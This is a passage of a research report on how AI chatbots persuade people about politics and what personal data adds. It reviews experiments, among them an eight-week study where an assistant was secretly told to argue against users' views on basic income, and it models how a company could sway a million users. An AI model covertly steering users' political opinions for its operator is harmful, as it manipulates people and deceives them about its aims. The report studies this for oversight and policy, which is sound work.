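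Another set of experiments shows how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot used the participant's stated preferences. An analysis after the fact identified personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues added a group whose chatbot did not personalize, and found no significant difference. A chatbot that talks about a person's concerns may persuade her through the arguments it makes about them rather than through the personalization itself, and researchers need a comparison group to separate the two effects.

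### Facts instead of profiles

Profiles explain little of why some chatbots are more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the difference comes mainly from the number of factual claims the chatbots make. They used GPT-4o to count the claims that a fact-checker could verify and found 466,769. On a sample, its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

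The researchers randomly assigned one of eight styles of argument to each conversation. Some came from psychology, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or hearing people out at length before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and listening at length did worse than the plain instruction.

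The styles that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the whole average benefit of personal data is worth about one and a half claims:

0.43 / 0.30 ≈ 1.4

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other styles. A campaign could therefore tell its chatbot to give every resident more facts about rents, without using the voter file.

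The evidence for this mechanism is strong but incomplete. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the settings, and 75% among models with only their developers' post-training. But the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or the relevance of its arguments. The results for reward modeling fit less well. In the open models, it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would predict a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of that gain probably came from better replies rather than more claims.

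### More persuasive and less accurate

Most of the claims were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. But accuracy fell in the settings that made chatbots more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Reward modeling also made open models slightly less accurate.

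The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings. It would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the false claims are not what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. Settings with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may simply make more mistakes.

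If falsehoods are a by-product, a duty of accuracy would protect people from being misinformed but might leave chatbots about as persuasive. The test with invented claims is weak evidence for that conclusion because it involved one model and only slightly changed the share of inaccurate claims.

### Memory, warmth and hidden signals

Several experiments in 2026 tested forms of personalization closer to those in commercial assistants. None was about elections, and their results conflict on whether personalization changes minds. Their most useful findings are that a chatbot can influence people without gaining their trust and that a more personal manner does not guarantee influence.

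Yazan and colleagues gave 407 British participants a fictional decision about flood barriers. Experts recommended a reserve budget for the project's risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and for some it added praise and emojis.

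The plain assistant was the most persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, when the assistant used only personal analogies or only warmth. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature changed trust significantly. The analogies made answers about 21 words longer without adding any information about the budget, and the researchers suggest that this padding weakened the arguments.

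Changes in confidence also did not lead to different decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. All the groups talked with an assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds without one.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found the opposite in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, in which 240 participants ranked three stocks. An assistant, also running on GPT-5.4, then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half of the participants, it connected each argument to their circumstances and values, such as their age, income, household and occupation. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the odds of moving further toward the assistant's ranking about doubled (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the assistant's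 style to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

The stock experiment is the best evidence in the group that a profile can add something to a chatbot that already adapts, since even the assistant without the profile had each person's initial ranking and her reasons for it. The result may differ from that of the flood-barrier experiment because the type of information was different. A person's income and age affect which investment suits her, while an analogy from her hobby doesn't help her judge whether a city needs a reserve budget. If so, the most useful facts about Anna in a debate on rents may be that she is a tenant and what she earns. Article 9 does not protect either fact unless it reveals her politics. The profiles in the stock experiment included ethnicity, which Article 9 does cover, but not party preference.

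Participants noticed the personalization and felt more influenced by it, but they did not rate the assistant as any more or less correct, trustworthy or likeable. Velez and colleagues predict that overt persuasion is more likely to cause a consumer backlash. In the stock experiment, the assistant argued openly in every group, and tailoring its arguments made it more influential without lowering its ratings.

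Personalization can also use signals people do not know they are sending. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the chatbot received these readings and adapted its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated those conversations 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side when it had the readings (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

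The experiment had only 24 people, so its result justifies little more than another experiment. The chatbot with the readings also had extra instructions, asked fewer questions and made more statements, and these differences might have been persuasive without any readings. The researchers did not show that it had judged anyone's emotions correctly. If the effect is real, a ban on keeping files of political opinions would do little to prevent it, because the chatbot needs each reading only for its next reply.

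Memory is the form of personalization most users are likely to encounter. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, both personalized groups said after the first day that they were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people whose chatbot had no personal information. One of those groups had a chatbot with nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalize may have been enough to put people off. By the end of the study, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task, though the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

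The same article describes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which access to past chats made a chatbot no more appealing but made people likelier to see it as a friend than as a tool. The table separates such impressions from changes in what people thought or did:

| Study | What the chatbot used | Trust and other ratings | Opinions and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies and hobbies | No significant change in trust | Less persuasive when neutral in tone; decisions about the same |
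| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | No detectable change | More movement toward the chatbot |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Seemed more persuasive while hidden | More movement toward the chatbot |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Past chats or a questionnaire | No closer, no more competent | Less inclined to follow advice at first |

A regulator who asked users whether they trusted a personalized assistant would therefore learn little about how much it influenced them. An audit has to measure users' opinions or decisions before and after the conversation.

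### What a rich profile might add

The small estimate for personalization is based on the data researchers supplied, which in the largest experiment was at most a person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine other survey answers. An assistant that has talked with Anna for months may know which newspapers she distrusts, which arguments changed her mind before, and that she worries about her mother's rent as well as her own. Velez and colleagues point out that everyday chatbots draw on such histories, which could make them more persuasive than the unfamiliar chatbots in survey experiments.

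The chatbots in the comparison groups also adapted to what people said, so the 0.43 points measure only the effect of knowing about a person in advance. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points more persuasive than a written message, but that difference reflects several more minutes of argument and probably more facts, as well as adaptation. The experiments therefore don't show how much of a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from responding to the individual.

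An experiment could separate these effects by recruiting people who agree to share several months of chats with an assistant. Researchers would choose political issues on which the chats give some evidence of a person's views, and randomly assign participants to five groups:

1. People in the control group have a conversation about something unrelated to politics.
2. The second group receives a fixed series of persuasive messages, whatever they type in reply.
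3. In the third group, a chatbot argues for the same position and adapts to their replies, but has no profile.
4. The fourth group talks with the same chatbot, which now has a profile from their past chats with all signs of political opinion removed.
5. For the fifth group, the chatbot has the complete profile.

Comparing the third and fifth groups would show how much a rich profile adds, and comparing the fourth and fifth would show how much its political part adds, which is the part Article 9 protects. The British experiments don't estimate the effect of the political part separately because they supplied party and ideology together with everything else. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much a chatbot gains by adapting to replies. All the persuasive groups should receive about the same number of factual claims, so that the effect of a longer answer isn't mistaken for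 the effect of better tailoring.

Removing political information from the profile would be the hardest step. Under the EU rulings, an indirect clue can reveal a political opinion, so the researchers would have to decide whether to keep Anna's interest in cycle lanes. They could run the experiment with both a narrow and a broad definition of political information, which would also show how much the results depend on which definition courts adopt.

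The number of participants depends on how small a benefit one wants to detect. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces this to 15. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points, each group needs about

2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 3,500 / d²

people. A benefit of two points would take roughly 900 people per group, or 4,500 in all. A benefit of 0.43 points would take about 19,000 per group, which is unrealistic if everyone has to hand over months of private chats. The smaller version would still be worth running. Two points would be almost a quarter of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured without personal data, and would make stored political profiles far more important to AI persuasion than the existing experiments suggest.

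## How often persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use

In experiments on dialogue, researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot, so the persuasive conversation always takes place. Anna uses her assistant for recipes and tax forms, and it has no opportunity to persuade her about rents until she mentions them, which she may not do for months. The number of people a chatbot persuades therefore depends on how often such conversations occur as well as on how well it argues.

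### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant to study persuasion in everyday use. It could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

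- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income.
- Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that argued openly against their view of basic income.

The confidential instruction let the assistant mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fit. Someone worried about losing a job to automation might read that regular payments to everyone are one proposed remedy, and then an argument for or against them. Velez and colleagues chose this topic to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and the topic is relevant to ordinary conversations about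 work and money.

| | Quiet persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The last row treats one survey question as a yes-or-no ballot proposal and counts neutral answers as "no". On that measure, chance alone could explain the effect of quiet persuasion. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also detected no effect and no clear sign that one was building.

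The open conversation's effect may not have lasted. Participants answered the questions immediately after the chat, and the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because quiet persuasion had so little effect.

### Why quiet persuasion did so little

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

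Most other political topics would have offered fewer chances for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work in 4.5%, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Rarity explains only part of the result. If it were the whole explanation, people who did encounter the argument would have changed their minds about as much as those in the open conversation. The confidential instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on them is

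0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. So few words left little room for the facts that seem to make chatbots persuasive.

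A trial in July suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to changing opinions. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effect on mental health with an assistant, which they had secretly told either to present the effect as good or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of quiet persuasion on basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. A company could therefore have more influence by secretly slanting its answers on a subject that users raise than by slipping remarks into conversations about something else.

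### What users noticed

People with the quietly persuasive assistant were somewhat more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 for each). The differences were much larger for the open chatbot, at 1.55 for persuasion and 1.28 for bias.

It is unclear how strongly this would deter a company. Participants trusted the quiet assistant as much as the ordinary one and sent it about as many messages. But their pay depended on having at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment could not show whether dissatisfied users would leave.

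Suspicion may also make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics and found it less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

### What the experiment shows about personalization

Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary written by their previous assistant, which could include their preferences and conversation history. The platform added the summary to the study assistant's instructions, so even the version that only mentioned a topic in passing had background information about many of its users. A chatbot can therefore have this information and still persuade very little when it mentions a topic so briefly.

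However, participants in all three groups could bring a summary, so the experiment did not vary personalization and cannot estimate its effect. The persuasive instruction also did not tell the assistant to use the summary in its arguments. An assistant that searched months of chats for the best moment and argument might be more persuasive.

### How often people raise politics

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on political conversations with an assistant. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 sampled American conversations with Claude from September 21 to 27, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers the election on November 3. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May.

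| When in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asks whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
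| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

The spring figure is lower than the 5.75% because it counts only conversations whose main subject is politics. The 0.01% corresponds to about 25 conversations in the sample, and EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) notes that it is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. The spring data give a similar order of magnitude. According to Free Systems, about 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation of any kind, and 3% of 0.5% is 0.015%.

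Elections increase these shares. Free Systems compared states with May primaries to states that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The share of conversations about elections or voting was roughly ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. An average over several months therefore understates how many people consult an assistant just before they vote.

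Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change. That is plausible for a presidential race but less so for a local judicial race, where even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates. Anthropic found that users asked for help choosing far more often in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests.

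The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a California voter facing 61 candidates for governor uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidates best matched his values. A user like this starts the conversation himself and supplies the political opinions needed to personalize it. The newspaper also found that campaign strategists were publishing more material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points. This could influence the answers many voters receive without the campaign needing data about any of them.

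The figures for Claude may not apply to other assistants. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of election questions people ask ChatGPT but does not give their share of conversations. Free Systems points out that surveys show half of American adults use chatbots, but that pollsters rarely ask about political use.

Political use of AI can look much more common in surveys that cover it than in conversation data. In the University of Amsterdam's survey, about one in six young adults said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice. Both kinds of figures can be right, because surveys count people while companies count conversations. If every user had 500 conversations a year and one in six users asked for voting advice once, those requests would make up about 0.03% of all conversations.

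### Open conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) examines what happens when people do talk with a chatbot about a candidate. According to Scientific American, the researchers recruited more than 2,000 American adults before the 2024 presidential election and asked them to rate their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

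A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). This shift was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opinions moved by about 10 points. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

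These are changes in ratings, and people may change a rating without changing their vote. Velez and colleagues measured a change of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The open conversation about basic income therefore had about three times the effect of the American conversations about Harris and only slightly more than those in Canada and Poland. One likely reason the American conversations about Harris had less effect is that most Americans had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris than of basic income.

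Conversations about policies other than basic income can also have large effects. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four chatbots with 12,988 people. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 14 points. The researchers estimated that a campaign advertisement would have raised it by about 6, based on the result of an earlier experiment adjusted to fit their participants.

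### A calculation for one million users

Suppose an assistant has a million users, and the company behind it wants them to support a ballot measure on basic income in eight weeks' time. The number of people it wins over is roughly

users × share who have a persuasive conversation × effect of the conversation × gain from personalization

Assume that each user has ten conversations a week, or 80 in total. If conversations of each type were spread randomly among users, the September figures would give these shares of people who have at least one:

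- Asking for voting advice: 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰ ≈ 0.8%, or 8,000 people
- Discussing elections or voting: 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰ ≈ 34%, or 336,000 people

The second number overestimates persuasive conversations, because some people raise elections repeatedly and many only want to know where to vote. This report uses it as a generous upper estimate for September's rate of use.

The table uses the 21 percentage points from the basic income experiment as the effect of an open conversation. In the large British experiments, personal data made conversations about 5% more persuasive, which would raise 21 points to about 22. The table also includes quiet persuasion of all one million users, with an effect of 1 point that already accounts for people who never encounter the topic.

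| Who the company tries to persuade | Won over without personal data | Won over with personal data | Added by the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 people who ask for voting advice, openly | 1,680 | 1,764 | 84 |
| 336,000 people who discuss the election, openly | 70,560 | 74,088 | 3,528 |
| All 1,000,000 users, quietly | 10,000 | 10,500 | 500 |

All these figures are rough. The 21 points were measured immediately after a conversation, among people whose chatbot argued against their view. A company that argued for one side would gain less from users who already agreed with it. For quiet persuasion, the experiment's margin of error runs from a loss of 16,000 people to a gain of 37,000. Nobody has measured whether personal data would increase its effect by 5%.

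Even so, the number of people reached matters more than personal data. Moving from the first row to the second multiplies the result by 42, while using personal data multiplies it by 1.05. Quiet persuasion wins over more people than the scenario in the first row because it reaches every user. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election.

A limit on political data would change the last factor in the formula. If the limit removed the whole personalization gain, the company would lose about 5% of its effect in each row. In the first row, the company could make up the loss by getting 400 more users to ask for advice. A news digest or suggested topics on the home page could do that without any information about users' politics, as they did in the experiment.

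Political data could also increase the number of persuadable people the company reaches, if it used the data to decide whom to approach. Suppose that a third of users are persuadable, and that the company wants to show a prompt about basic income to only 100,000 people, to avoid complaints. If it chooses them at random, it reaches about 33,000 persuadable users. With perfect profiles it would reach 100,000, three times as many. Real profiles contain many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still be much larger than 5%. None of these experiments measured this gain, because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random instead of choosing the most persuadable.
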